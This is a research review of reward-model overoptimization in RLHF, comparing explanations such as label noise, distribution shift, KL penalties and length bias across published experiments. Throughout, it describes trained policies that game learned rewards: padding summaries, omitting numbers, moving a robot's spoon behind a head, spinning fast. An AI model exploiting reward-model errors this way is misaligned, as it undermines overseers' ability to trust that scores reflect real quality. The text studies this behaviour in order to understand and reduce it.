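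The curve is an average over many prompts, and individual prompts don't always follow it. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the best of 10 responses by proxy score was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was about a tornado, and its gold score was −0.34 even though its proxy score was nearly four times as high. The best of 30,000 was a sentence about potholes with a gold score of 0.55, higher than the sponge answer's. The gold model's scores are evidently a poor measure of riddle answers, but they define what counts as correct here, so this doesn't affect the test.

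Finite-sample error remains a possible cause, since Gao and colleagues got better gold scores with more comparisons. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. More data usually also means more training steps, but they found that extra steps alone barely helped. Four passes over 2,000 comparisons reduced the validation loss (the prediction error on held-out comparisons) only from 0.686 to 0.684, while a single pass over 8,000 different comparisons reduced it to 0.655.

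Both the noise explanation and distribution shift predict this, because a larger sample of the starting policy's responses contains more of the unusual ones that win when *n* is large. With 90,000 comparisons in every case, β was smaller for larger proxy reward models, so the damage from selection depended on reward-model size as well as the number of labels.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mostly to responses outside the proxy's training range, because independent, normally distributed noise would only slow the rise in gold score. They interpret α as reflecting this noise and β as reflecting the failure outside the training range. This interpretation of the curves is reasonable, but they did not test it by changing the training data's range.

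### Changing a third of the labels

In September 2026, Aouad and colleagues repeated the gold-model design with newer models and added a direct comparison of clean and noisy labels. Their gold model has 70 billion parameters, and their proxies have 0.6, 1.7 or 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and tested them on 128 new prompts, with 8,192 responses to each.

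Each noisy label was drawn once at random, using the Bradley-Terry formula with the gold scores. As a result, 33.6 percent of the 300,000 labels differed from the clean ones.

Their main finding concerns the highest average gold score that a proxy reaches at any *n*. This peak grows roughly in proportion to

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\, K)}$$

where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the KL divergence that the policy is allowed. The formula comes from a simple selection problem. If rewards are normally distributed, the best of *m* responses is on average about √(2 log *m*) standard deviations above the mean. A KL divergence of *K* allows a policy to pick the best of roughly $e^K$ responses. But *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* responses, and the data provide no basis for choosing among any others. Whichever limit is lower determines the gain. Someone with few comparisons gets nothing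 from selecting harder, and someone who barely selects gets nothing from more comparisons.

Additional data soon add little because logarithms grow slowly. Increasing the number of comparisons *M* 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, raises √log *M* by only 40 percent.

Noisy labels change these results little. In the theory, the upper limit on the gain is the same with clean and noisy labels, and the gain lost to noise becomes negligible as the data grow. In the experiment with the smallest proxy and best-of-*n*, the formula accounted for 99.2 percent of the variation in peak gold score with clean labels and 95.1 percent with noisy ones. Aouad and colleagues suspect that the fit is looser with noisy labels because the noise needs more comparisons to average out. A formula with log *M* in place of its square root did about as well in both cases, so the square root is not firmly established for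 that proxy.

Larger datasets also brought more varied prompts and more training, so the growth of the peak with *M* is not purely an effect of reducing noise. Every prompt contributed 300 comparisons, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest covered 1,000. The proxies saw each comparison once, in batches of 600, so the proxy with the least data received a single training update. The fits use only the highest point of each gold curve, so they measure how much selection can achieve, not what causes a later fall.

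The type of noise also matters. With Bradley-Terry labels, most errors involve responses that the gold model scores almost equally, so choosing the wrong one lowers the gold score only slightly. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* points out that real annotators disagree more on complex or ambiguous prompts, which could make a reward model less accurate on whole classes of questions. Still, even cruder noise degrades reward models only gradually. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter reward model's accuracy on a standard benchmark fell from 84.3 to 75.7 percent when half of its training labels were random.

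Aouad and colleagues' proofs use an ideal proxy that scores each response at its expected gold reward, given the comparisons. If the comparisons provide no information about a response, its score is the average. Under the theory's assumptions, the expected proxy reward and the expected gold reward are then equal for any policy that chooses using only the prompt and the comparisons, so optimizing this proxy further can't reduce the expected gold reward, however few or noisy the labels are. A shortage of good data can explain why a reward model fails to find the best responses, but for the gold reward to fall, the model must also give high scores to responses about which its data provide little information.

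### Errors that averaging removes and errors that remain

If those unjustified high scores arise by chance, different reward models should give them to different responses, and averaging the models' scores should help. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) reports a gold-model experiment with 25 percent label noise in which performance stayed close to its best level through 10,000 steps of PPO when ensembles of small reward models were used with a light KL penalty. The ensembles also helped at 35 percent noise.

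Eisenstein and colleagues obtained less favorable results with human preference labels. They compared single models from their set of 25 with averages of five. On Reddit summaries, the summary selected by a single 3-billion-parameter reward model was better than the starting policy's in 85.3 percent of cases. Averaging five models raised this to 87.3 percent when they differed only in their fine-tuning seeds, and to 90 percent when they had different pretraining seeds.

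The larger gain reflects how often models from different pretraining runs disagree. For both summaries and assistant dialogue, two such models chose different winners from the same 16 responses more than half the time. The improvement from averaging them is good evidence that chance in training causes some of the error.

Those win rates came from the judgments of a larger reward model trained on the same comparisons, so it may have shared some of the errors. Reinforcement learning changed the policies more than best-of-*n* did, and the larger model's scores sometimes fell while the proxy objective improved. This happened most with single reward models and least with pretraining ensembles. Eisenstein and colleagues found more reward hacking when they used Google's PaLM 2 as the judge, which had not been trained on these comparisons.

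Some failures survived even the more diverse ensembles:

- In assistant dialogue, about 8 percent of both the preferred and the rejected training responses used a list format. After reinforcement learning, about half of the responses did, both for three of the five individual reward models and for their average.
- Reddit summaries doubled in length, and the longest passage they shared with the original post also doubled. Preferred summaries in the training data were only slightly longer than rejected ones.
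- When the reward was for factual consistency, summaries of news articles became shorter and left out numbers, which is an easy way to avoid getting them wrong.

These failures are evidence against pure noise as the explanation. Averaging five models removes 80 percent of the variance of their errors if those errors are independent and equally variable, but it doesn't reduce an error that all five share, as in the padding example. Random differences in initialization and training order might make one model overrate long summaries, but they would be unlikely to do so in all five. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the models all extrapolate from the training data in the same wrong way. The summaries fit this explanation well, since a slight preference for length in the data became a large one in the policy's output.

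However, all five models learned from the same comparisons, so they could all have picked up the same chance pattern in that sample. Yuntao Bai and colleagues avoided this problem in an earlier experiment, described by Eisenstein and colleagues, by training two reward models on separate parts of a preference dataset. They optimized a policy against one model and measured it with the other. Both models' scores rose, but a gap opened between them as the policy moved away from its starting point. Part of the first model's score was therefore specific to that model, as we would expect from noise. The gap can't reveal errors that both models made, and they may have shared some because both started from networks pretrained on the same data.

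### When random error can reverse the gain

Independent, normally distributed noise never reverses the gain, but this result depends on the shape of the noise. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study other shapes, with the proxy reward equal to the true reward plus an error. Their results depend mostly on how common extreme errors are. They call an error *heavy-tailed* if the probability of a value above *x* falls more slowly than any exponential as *x* grows, and *light-tailed* otherwise.

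With heavy-tailed error, a KL penalty offers little protection. Raising the probability of a rare set of responses from *q* to *p* adds a KL divergence of about *p* log(*p*/*q*). Suppose the probability of an error above *x* is 1/*x*³ for large *x*. A policy that produces errors above 1,000 in 1% of responses gains at least 10 points of average proxy reward with a KL divergence of about 0.16. One that produces errors above 100,000 in 0.01% of responses also gains at least 10 points, with a KL divergence of only 0.0025. Continuing this way, one can construct a policy that is almost indistinguishable from the starting policy and has arbitrarily high proxy reward, but no more true reward.

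With a light tail, this trick requires a large KL divergence. If the probability of an error above *x* is $e^{-x}$, producing errors above 1,000 one percent of the time requires a KL divergence of about 10. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error is also independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty raises the best policy's true reward without bound. The result for heavy tails is weaker in one respect, because it shows that bad policies with high proxy reward exist near the starting policy but not that training will find them.

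Kwa and colleagues then looked for heavy tails in two public reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one with 7 billion. Scores for 16,000 responses from a chat model were roughly normally distributed, and so were the smaller reward model's scores for 30,000 sequences of random tokens. The larger model's scores for random tokens were ambiguous. Random samples seldom contain the most extreme cases, so they also searched directly for text that the larger model would overrate. The best text they found was very improbable, so producing it one percent of the time would require a KL divergence of about 13, and doing so would raise the average reward by less than 0.03. A stronger search might find worse cases, but these tests gave no evidence that heavy tails cause the problem.

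Light-tailed, independent error should not have produced the fall that Gao and colleagues saw. Kwa and colleagues think the error in that study's proxies depended on the true reward, so that the responses with the largest errors also tended to be bad. They acknowledge that OpenAI's reward models may instead have had heavier tails than the public ones.

A proxy's error can depend on true quality without systematically favoring bad responses. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which true quality is standard normal and the error averages zero at every level of quality. The proxy is exact for responses with quality above 1 or below −1, but adds random error with a standard deviation of 2 to the rest. Responses with a proxy score of at least 1 have an average quality of 0.74. For those with a score of at least 3, the average is only 0.34, because most are mid-quality responses with large positive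 errors.

As in the earlier example with correct and wrong answers, noise reverses the gain because the noise is larger for middling responses than for excellent ones. A real reward model could have this kind of noise if its training data included few of the worse responses, but this error would be hard to distinguish from distribution shift.

### Correct labels and robots that fail anyway

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) varied several suspected causes separately. They used simulated robots with known true rewards, so they could label comparisons perfectly and measure the outcome without a proxy. The robot arms had to reach a target, feed a person with a spoon, or scratch an itch. For each task, the researchers trained a small reward network on 52,326 correctly labeled comparisons of robot behavior and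 then trained a policy on the learned reward.

| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new comparisons | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The learned reward was higher for these failing policies than for the successful ones trained on the true reward. Reinforcement learning had therefore optimized the learned reward effectively, and the failures came from the reward model. In the feeding task, the robot usually approached from the front in the training data, so the reward model learned to reward a smaller *signed* distance between spoon and mouth. The policy could make this distance negative by moving the spoon behind the person's head. The reaching arm learned to spin fast because speed was weakly correlated with success in the comparisons.

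More comparisons helped in one task but hardly at all in the others. When the number of comparisons increased from 780 to 52,326, success at feeding rose from 5.7 to 60.3 percent, but success at scratching rose only from 0 to 1.3 percent. The larger dataset was less varied than you might expect from its size, because it consisted of every possible pairing of 324 recorded attempts. All the attempts came from a competent policy with varying amounts of random action mixed in, so they may have included little of the behavior that the new policies discovered.

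Removing irrelevant inputs such as joint speeds greatly improved the reaching policy. It did not help with feeding, where the misleading input was the spoon's position, which the reward model needed. Larger reward networks gave no consistent improvement. In a separate feeding comparison, success fell from 97 percent when the reward model could observe all relevant information to 4 percent when it could not observe the food. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99 percent of the time without observing the food, so the missing information mattered for learning the reward but not for performing the task.

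Label noise was harmful too, even in small amounts. Tien and colleagues simulated an annotator who chose according to Bradley-Terry probabilities and so made mistakes mainly on close comparisons. Fewer than 3 percent of the labels were wrong, and the reward model's accuracy on new comparisons stayed high, but the resulting policy performed far worse. Accuracy figures like those in *Beyond Binary Preferences* can therefore fail to reflect much of the harm that noise does. Adding more comparisons with the same proportion of errors appeared to make the policy worse, whereas it should have improved if the errors were averaging out.

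In the feeding task, label noise seems to have caused harm mostly by making it easier for the reward model to rely on the wrong features, which then drew the policy into unfamiliar behavior. Tien and colleagues used a version of KL divergence to estimate how far each policy's behavior had moved from the reward model's training data. Label noise raised this distance from 4.7 to 13.2 when the reward model received irrelevant inputs, but only from 7.0 to 8.0 when it didn't. The networks were small and the main comparison used three runs per result, so these figures may not carry over to language models.

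Label noise is thus best seen as something that can worsen reward hacking, since the gold score fell in 2022 without label noise and robots failed with perfect labels. Finite-sample error is a stronger candidate because both new comparisons and averaging improved results, but it explains little about the failures that every ensemble member shared. If an average of many reward models, each trained on fresh comparisons of the starting policy's responses, still led to summaries twice as long, chance in the data could not explain the extra length.

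## A summarizer trained beyond its reward model's data

More comparisons reduce a reward model's finite-sample error but may not help if the responses compared differ from those it later has to score. Ackermann and colleagues argue that overoptimization arises because the reward model learns from the starting policy's responses and then has to score a later policy's. They tested this on summarization by correcting the reward model for the shift without collecting new labels, and the summaries improved substantially. However, they also got most of the improvement by keeping the old reward model and changing only the KL penalty, which weakens the evidence that distribution shift was the cause.

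### Why unlimited data may not be enough

Suppose readers judge a summary only by how many details it includes from the original post. They prefer two or four details to one, which is too few, or five, which is too many.

| Details in the summary | True reward | Share of starting policy's summaries | Share of later policy's summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 49% | 1% |
| 2 | 8 | 49% | 1% |
| 4 | 8 | 1% | 49% |
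| 5 | 5 | 1% | 49% |

Suppose also that the reward model's score can only be a straight-line function of the number of details, so each extra detail raises or lowers the score by the same amount. In the starting policy's data, nearly all comparisons between summaries with different numbers of details are between one detail and two, and the best-fitting line slopes upward. A policy trained on this reward will add details. Once it mostly writes summaries with four or five details, the best-fitting line for those summaries slopes downward, but the reward model still gives higher scores to summaries with more details.

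Further comparisons of the starting policy's summaries would not help, because the upward line is already the best one for them. To state this generally, let $L_i(\theta)$ be the expected prediction error of a reward model with parameters θ on comparisons of the current policy's responses. Let $\theta^{\circ}$ be the parameters that unlimited data from the starting policy would produce, and $\theta^{*}$ the ones that minimize $L_i$. Then, by definition,

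$$L_i(\theta^{\circ}) \ge L_i(\theta^{*})$$

The two sides of the inequality are generally equal only before the policy has changed. The inequality doesn't determine how large the gap becomes, so that can only be found by experiment.

The argument also depends on the reward model fitting a straight line. With unlimited data, a reward model that could represent a curve would learn all four true rewards correctly, because the starting policy occasionally writes four or five details. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge this when they describe overoptimization as covariate shift under model misspecification. Covariate shift means that the inputs change while the rule for labeling them stays the same, and misspecification here means only that the model class is limited.

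Their simplest demonstration is designed to meet both conditions. The true reward is a surface with many peaks over two dimensions, and the reward model's network has only four hidden units. PPO first raised the true reward and then lowered it. When they corrected the reward model for the shift every 200,000 samples, the policy came close to the optimum in three rounds.

Their language-model experiments don't test whether a limited model class is necessary. The 1-billion-parameter reward model may well have been too simple to imitate the 8-billion-parameter gold model, but checking this would require training a larger reward model on the same comparisons. Gao and colleagues found that larger proxies suffered less from heavy selection, which is consistent with this idea.

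### Making old comparisons stand in for new ones

The obvious remedy for shift is to label the current policy's responses. Importance weighting is a cheaper alternative that reuses the old comparisons but counts some of them more than others. If the current policy is three times as likely as the starting policy to produce a certain pair of responses, that pair should count three times. For a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$, the weight is

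$$\rho = \frac{\pi_i(y_w \mid x)\,\pi_i(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_1(y_w \mid x)\,\pi_1(y_l \mid x)}$$

where $\pi_1$ is the starting policy and $\pi_i$ the current one. The probability of the prompt and the probability that an annotator prefers $y_w$ would appear in both the numerator and the denominator, so they cancel. Multiplying each comparison's prediction error by ρ and averaging gives an unbiased estimate of the error on the current policy's responses. Both policies are language models whose probabilities we can compute, so this takes no new labels or samples.

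The estimate can be very unstable. In a dataset of 10,000 comparisons from the invented starting policy, only about two would compare a four-detail summary with a five-detail one. The later policy is 49 times as likely to write each kind of summary, so each such comparison has a weight of 49 × 49 = 2,401. The weights average 1, so these two comparisons would have about 48 percent of the total weight. About one dataset in seven would contain no such comparison.

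Ackermann and colleagues prove an upper limit on how much worse the weighted reward model can be than the best one for the current policy. The limit is proportional to the largest possible weight and, for ordinary neural networks, shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of comparisons. With a largest weight of 2,401, the same guarantee would therefore require nearly 6 million times as many comparisons as with equal weights.

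In practice, they trained in stages. The policy first learned from 100,000 samples with the original reward model. They then computed the weights, retrained the reward model on the same 278,496 comparisons, and trained the policy on another 100,000 samples. Each time they changed the reward model, they also measured the KL penalty from the latest policy instead of the starting one, and reset PPO's optimizer and its value function, the network that predicts how much reward to expect.

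The main experiments used a gold model both to label the comparisons and to judge the results. The win rate is the share of a policy's summaries that the gold model scores above the dataset's reference summaries. For Pythia 1B, an open model with 1 billion parameters, the starting policy had a win rate of 17.8 percent. PPO raised it to 62.9 percent, while the new method raised it to 71.4 percent with two stages and 73.6 percent with three. These are averages over three seeds, each with its own starting policy and comparisons. The standard deviations for PPO and the new method were below 3 percentage points, so the improvement over PPO is unlikely to be chance.

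The method also helped in single runs with other models. The win rate of a 6.9-billion-parameter policy rose from 64.9 to 79.8 percent. When OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano supplied the labels and judged the summaries, the win rate for Pythia 1B rose from 57.0 to 70.4 percent. Gains were smaller on a chatbot task, for example from 66.1 to 69.5 percent with the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5.

### Weights that barely differ from 1

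To reduce the instability, Ackermann and colleagues did not use the exact weights in their language-model experiments. They applied two standard ways of limiting extreme weights together. If ρ is the exact weight, the one they used is

$$w = \left(\frac{\rho}{0.9 + 0.1\rho}\right)^{0.001}$$

The fraction cannot exceed 10, however large ρ becomes, so *w* cannot exceed $10^{0.001}$, or about 1.0023. *w* can get arbitrarily close to zero, but the exponent keeps most weights below 1 close to 1 as well.

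| Exact weight ρ | Weight used |
|---|---|
| Extremely large | 1.0023 |
| 2,401 | 1.0023 |
| 1 | 1 |
| 1/2,401 | 0.992 |
| $10^{-50}$ | 0.891 |
| $10^{-301}$ | 0.500 |

A comparison loses half its influence only when its two responses together have become about $10^{301}$ times less likely. In the invented example, the two comparisons between four and five details would have 0.02 percent of the total weight instead of 48 percent, and the reward model would still give higher scores to summaries with more details. Weights this close to equal can correct very little of the shift that the theory describes, even though real reward models are much more flexible than a straight line and a policy can change the probability of a whole summary by an enormous factor.

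The paper's rule of thumb is to choose an exponent that yields roughly the geometric mean of the probability ratios for individual tokens (the word pieces a language model produces one at a time). For a pair of responses with 106 tokens each, as in the chatbot experiments, that exponent would be 1/212, or about 0.0047. The exponent of 0.001 is about a fifth of that.

If the weights are almost equal, the retrained reward model has learned from almost the same data as the original, but it may still help. Two reward models trained on the same comparisons can make different chance errors, for instance because the comparisons came in a different order. Eisenstein and colleagues found such differences between reward models that shared all their training labels. A policy that has learned over 100,000 samples to exploit the first model's errors would then lose part of that advantage when the second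 model replaces it. This benefit would come from reducing noise, not from the weighting.

An obvious control would be to retrain the reward model at the same points with every weight set to 1 and the rest of the method unchanged. Ackermann and colleagues report no such run. If equal weights worked as well, the benefit of retraining would come from replacing the reward model. If they worked clearly worse over several seeds, that would be good evidence that correcting for shift matters. It would also help to compare directly how accurately the two reward models rank the later policy's summaries.

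The paper does test different exponents. Without the mixing constant, exponents of 0.001, 0.003, 0.01 and 0.03 gave win rates of 74.3, 70.0, 74.3 and 72.2 percent after two stages, compared with 64.4 percent for PPO. With an exponent of 0.03, a comparison with an exact weight of $10^{-50}$ would have a weight of only 0.03, so the weighting goes from very slight to strong across this range. If the weighting caused the improvement, one might expect stronger weighting to help more. The win rates show no such trend, but stronger weighting also makes the reward model noisier, which could have offset any added benefit.

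### Changing only the KL reference

The method changes several things at once, so Ackermann and colleagues also tested parts of it separately, using Pythia 1B and one seed. One run reset the value function and optimizer but kept the original reward model and KL penalty. Another kept the original reward model and changed only the policy from which the KL penalty is measured.

| Training method | Win rate | Gold score |
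|---|---|---|
| PPO | 59.6% | −8.62 |
| PPO with resets only | 60.0% | −8.41 |
| PPO with new KL reference only | 67.5% | −7.71 |
| Full method, two stages | 68.6% | −7.56 |
| Full method, three stages | 71.7% | −7.28 |

The new KL reference alone added 7.9 points to PPO's win rate. The full method added 9.0 points with two stages and 12.1 with three, so the KL change reproduces 88 percent of the two-stage gain and 65 percent of the three-stage gain. For gold score, the shares are 86 and 68 percent.

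The fair percentage depends on how long each policy trained. In the main summarization comparison, PPO and the three-stage method each used 300,000 samples, and the two-stage method used 200,000. The paper doesn't state a length for the run with only a new KL reference. If that run also used 300,000 samples, 65 percent is the right figure. If it used 200,000, the right comparison is with the two-stage method, which leaves almost no effect to attribute to the reweighted reward model.

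The differences between these runs are also small compared with the variation between experiments. PPO scored 59.6 percent here but 64.4 percent in the test of different exponents. The two experiments may have used different starting policies, which would affect every method within an experiment and leave the differences between methods more stable. But with only one pair of runs, the difference between 67.5 and 68.6 percent could be due to chance.

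The ablation also lacks one combination, a reweighted reward model with the original KL reference. Without it, we can't tell how much retraining the reward model would achieve alone, or whether it helps only when the policy is free to move further. The 65 and 88 percent figures come from changing the KL reference first, and the shares could be quite different in the other order.

It may seem odd that changing the reference helps at all. One possible reason is that it weakens the penalty. If the first stage reaches its favored policy, that policy is proportional to $\pi_1 \exp(r/\beta)$. Using it as the new reference gives a favored policy proportional to

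$$\pi_1 \exp(r/\beta) \times \exp(r/\beta) = \pi_1 \exp(2r/\beta)$$

A single run with half the penalty, β/2, would have the same optimal policy. With three stages, the default β of 0.05 is effectively about 0.017.

Ackermann and colleagues therefore also ran ordinary PPO with different values of β. Lowering it to 0.03 improved the gold score, which suggests that the penalty was holding back the baseline in the main comparison. Some of the stall in PPO's true reward may have occurred because the penalty kept the policy from improving further, rather than because the reward model gave misleading scores. But no value of β matched the full method, so a weaker penalty can't be the whole explanation.

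In a follow-up, *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) studied the KL change on its own, using the same summarization task and gold model. They trained with a version of GRPO and tuned the penalty separately for each method. With the original reward model throughout, regularly resetting the KL reference raised Pythia 1B's win rate from 62.2 to 78.1 percent. This 15.9-point gain is larger than the full method's 10.7-point gain over PPO in the earlier study. The gains aren't strictly comparable, because the studies differ in training algorithm and tuning, and resets need many more training steps. But the result shows that a large improvement doesn't require a new reward model.

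The resets also helped Pythia 2.8B and the smallest Qwen model, but not the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen, which scored 82.5 percent without them and 82.0 percent with them. Neither a constant weaker penalty nor one that weakened on a schedule matched the resets for Pythia 1B.

The follow-up attributes the benefit to optimizer dynamics. A policy is at a *sharp* maximum of the proxy reward if small changes to its parameters would greatly reduce that reward, and at a *flat* maximum if they would not. Ackermann and colleagues argue that sharp maxima are more often errors in the reward model, because nearly identical responses should not differ greatly in quality. Long training after each reset tends to lead the policy toward flatter maxima. In their runs, the size of the gradient rose just after each reset and later fell. As it fell, so did the reward model's error on the policy's current summaries,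 even though the reward model had not changed.

This pattern alone does not show that flatness makes the reward more accurate, since longer training could produce both the flatness and the accuracy. A more direct test added a penalty on the size of the gradient. With a small Qwen model, stronger penalties led to lower reward-model error, in some cases lower than at the start of training. The mathematical argument assumes continuous actions and a smooth true reward, which don't describe text well, but this experiment changes the suspected cause directly. Resets were less reliable on a chatbot task, where a 3-billion-parameter policy trained with resets won 49.2 percent of its comparisons, compared with 52.8 percent with an ordinary KL penalty and 59.2 percent with the gradient penalty.

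Distribution shift could still be the source of the reward model's errors, because an optimizer that steers toward responses the reward model can score accurately would avoid those errors whatever caused them. But the resets are evidence against the simple version of the explanation, in which a policy does worse the further it moves from the reward model's data. Resetting the reference lets the policy move further from the starting policy, and the summaries got better.

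### Collecting new labels in each round

A stronger test of distribution shift would train the reward model on comparisons of the later policy's own responses. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) did this in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, on a chatbot task over four rounds. In each round, the latest policy wrote two responses to each of 1,000 instructions, and a gold model with 7 billion parameters chose the better of each pair. They then trained a new reward model from the same initial network and optimized a policy against it with PPO. The policy had 410 million parameters, and the main reward models had 70 million.

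They tested three ways of choosing which comparisons to train the reward model on: the latest 1,000 only, a sample of 1,000 drawn equally from all rounds, or everything collected so far, which came to 4,000 by the last round. In these tests, the policy restarted from the original policy every time, with the same very small KL penalty. Changing the KL reference therefore can't explain these results, though it could explain those of the summarization experiments.

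In the first round, the gold score collapsed below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, it stayed positive at such divergences with all three methods. The gains shrank after about three rounds, and a little overoptimization remained after the fourth.

The results from training reward models on only the latest comparisons are the best evidence for distribution shift in either study. The first-round and fourth-round reward models learned from the same number of comparisons, started from the same network, and trained policies that began in the same place. The main difference was which policy had written the responses being compared. The later policy's responses may also have been easier to learn from for another reason, such as a clearer difference in quality between the two responses in each pair. Wolf and colleagues ran only four seeds for this version, compared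 with eight for the others.

A second result fits the same explanation. Wolf and colleagues measured how much the distribution of the proxy's scores differed from that of the gold model's scores during training. In every round, the difference grew again after the policy's responses stopped resembling those used to train that round's reward model. It grew fastest in the first round, whose reward model had been trained only on the starting policy's responses.

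Using all the comparisons worked best, especially at KL divergences between 50 and 200. This result doesn't separate the effect of shift from that of data quantity, because the fourth-round reward model had both newer responses and four times as many comparisons as the first-round model. Noise was probably severe with so little data, as it was with the smallest datasets that Gao and colleagues tried. Mixing old and new comparisons in a sample of 1,000 also worked slightly better than using only the newest. That makes sense when the policy restarts each time, since the reward model must score responses from the starting policy as well as the most heavily optimized ones and those in between.

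New responses also help little without good labels. Ackermann and colleagues tested an earlier method that retrains the reward model on the current policy's summaries but labels them automatically, preferring the meaning that the policy expresses most often. Its win rate averaged 57.1 percent, below ordinary PPO's, and varied widely between seeds.

Better labels may also come too late to fix a policy that has already gone wrong. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the previous round's policy instead of restarting, the average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth round. They attribute this to the policy's responses becoming too uniform for further training to improve them. Someone who tested new labels only by continuing from the old policy might wrongly conclude that distribution shift had played no part.

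To separate the effect of distribution shift from that of data quantity, one would train one reward model on 4,000 comparisons of the starting policy's responses and another on 1,000 comparisons from each of the four rounds. One would then optimize a fresh policy against each, using the same KL penalty. Wolf and colleagues did not train the first reward model. If the two policies did equally well, the advantage of using all the comparisons would come from having more data. If the second policy did better, its advantage would come from the newer responses.

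## Longer and more formatted answers under a learned reward model

When Eisenstein and colleagues averaged five reward models, the resulting policy's Reddit summaries still doubled in length. A common explanation is that reward models reward length itself. This combines three claims that each need their own evidence: longer answers score higher because they are longer, policies therefore learn to write more, and the extra length makes their answers worse.

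### How much reward remains at a fixed length

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) was the first strong test, and used PPO to train 7-billion-parameter policies on three datasets. WebGPT contains human comparisons of long answers to open questions, Stack contains technical answers with preferences based on upvotes, and RLCD contains dialogues with automatically generated preferences.

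Answers grew longer on all three datasets. To see how much of the reward gain depended on length, the researchers grouped answers into 20-token length bins and compared the average reward before and after training within each bin. On WebGPT, PPO raised the reward by 0.82 overall but by only 0.02 within bins. They also trained policies on a reward that depended only on length and was highest at a chosen target, such as 156 tokens for WebGPT.

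| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens before training | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average tokens after PPO | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of reward gain within length bins | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate with the learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate with the length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Win rate of the longest of 8 untrained answers | 48% | 57% | 52% |

The win rates are against the starting policy. They come from 12 simulated annotators built on OpenAI models, which may favor length themselves.

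The 2 percent figure for WebGPT is less reliable than it looks, because few answers from before training were similar in length to answers from after it. With a KL penalty three times as strong, the lengths overlapped more and the figure was 15 percent.

A low share also doesn't show that the reward model rewards length. Suppose a reward model scores answers only by the number of facts they contain, and each fact takes 20 tokens. A policy that goes from five facts to ten will gain nothing within any length bin, even though length itself doesn't affect the score.

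The length-only reward is a stronger test, but it changed more than length. On WebGPT, it produced answers averaging 118 tokens, about half as long as those from ordinary PPO, yet they won nearly as often as the PPO answers. Choosing the longest of eight answers from the model before PPO training gave an average of 141 tokens, but these answers won less than half the time. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discourages repetition, so the policy has to reach the target length by being more descriptive. Without the penalty, the length-only policy's win rate on WebGPT fell to 53 percent. A reward for length can therefore improve answers indirectly, and a learned reward that does no better has added little.

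Changes to PPO shortened many answers, but every successful run still produced longer answers than the starting policy. Changing the preference data had a larger effect for Stack. The researchers removed comparisons until longer and shorter answers won equally often at each difference in length. The correlation between reward and length fell from 0.55 to −0.09, and the new policy's answers averaged 148 tokens, shorter than before training. They also won 57 percent of comparisons with ordinary PPO's answers. For RLCD, the same procedure barely lowered the correlation, from 0.67 to 0.62, and answers still grew to 82 tokens. Answers grew longer only where reward remained strongly correlated with length, as we would expect if that correlation caused the growth.

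The reward models also exaggerated the preference for longer answers in their data. Always choosing the longer answer would match only 55.7 percent of WebGPT's labels, the lowest of the three datasets, yet WebGPT's reward model had the highest correlation with length, at 0.72. Singhal and colleagues found that the reward models had low confidence on most training comparisons. Where their confidence was high, they mostly scored the longer answer higher, even when people had preferred the shorter one.

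### Length as a sign of information

Longer answers may also score higher because they usually contain more information. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2024) divides an answer's quality into two parts. *Desirability* covers properties that do not depend on length, such as correctness and consistency. *Information mass* is the amount of information in the answer, which they measure with conditional entropy. In their account, length affects scores mainly through information mass.

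Their best evidence comes from answers that are longer but no more informative. When they repeated a GPT-4 answer three times, GPT-4 as a judge preferred the result to an ordinary answer less than half the time. Long answers full of unrelated details did much worse. They also asked GPT-4 to write within different word limits. Its win rate against its ordinary answers rose from 21 percent at an average of 146 words to 71 percent at 708, then fell to 67 percent at 913.

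Human raters also preferred GPT-4's detailed answers to its ordinary ones, choosing them in 61.6 percent of comparisons. They chose its concise answers over the ordinary ones in only 10.8 percent. The 25 raters were technology professionals and researchers who knew language models well, so other users may want less detail.

Hu and colleagues also scored these answers with ten reward models. All ten scored detailed answers highest and concise answers lowest, the same order in which people ranked them. They treat this as evidence of length bias, but an accurate reward model would also produce that order. Scoring the repeated answers would have been more informative, because a reward model that rewards length itself should score three copies of an answer above one.

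Annotators may choose a long answer because it looks thorough, so a reward model can agree with them and still be wrong. In that case, the length bias is a form of misspecification.

### Changing length and little else

Comparing a reward model's scores for two responses that differ only in length would show whether it rewards length itself. But Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Reward Hacking* that it is hard to cut a 100-word response to 50 words without changing anything else.

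Simpler methods use existing answers. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) plots average reward against length and calls reward models' sensitivity to length a "plausible contributor" to reward hacking. However, the plot mixes different prompts, and prompts that call for long answers may also get better ones. Singhal and colleagues avoid this problem by calculating correlations within sets of eight answers to the same prompt. But the longest answer in a set often contains the most information, so these correlations still can't separate the effect of length from the effect of information.

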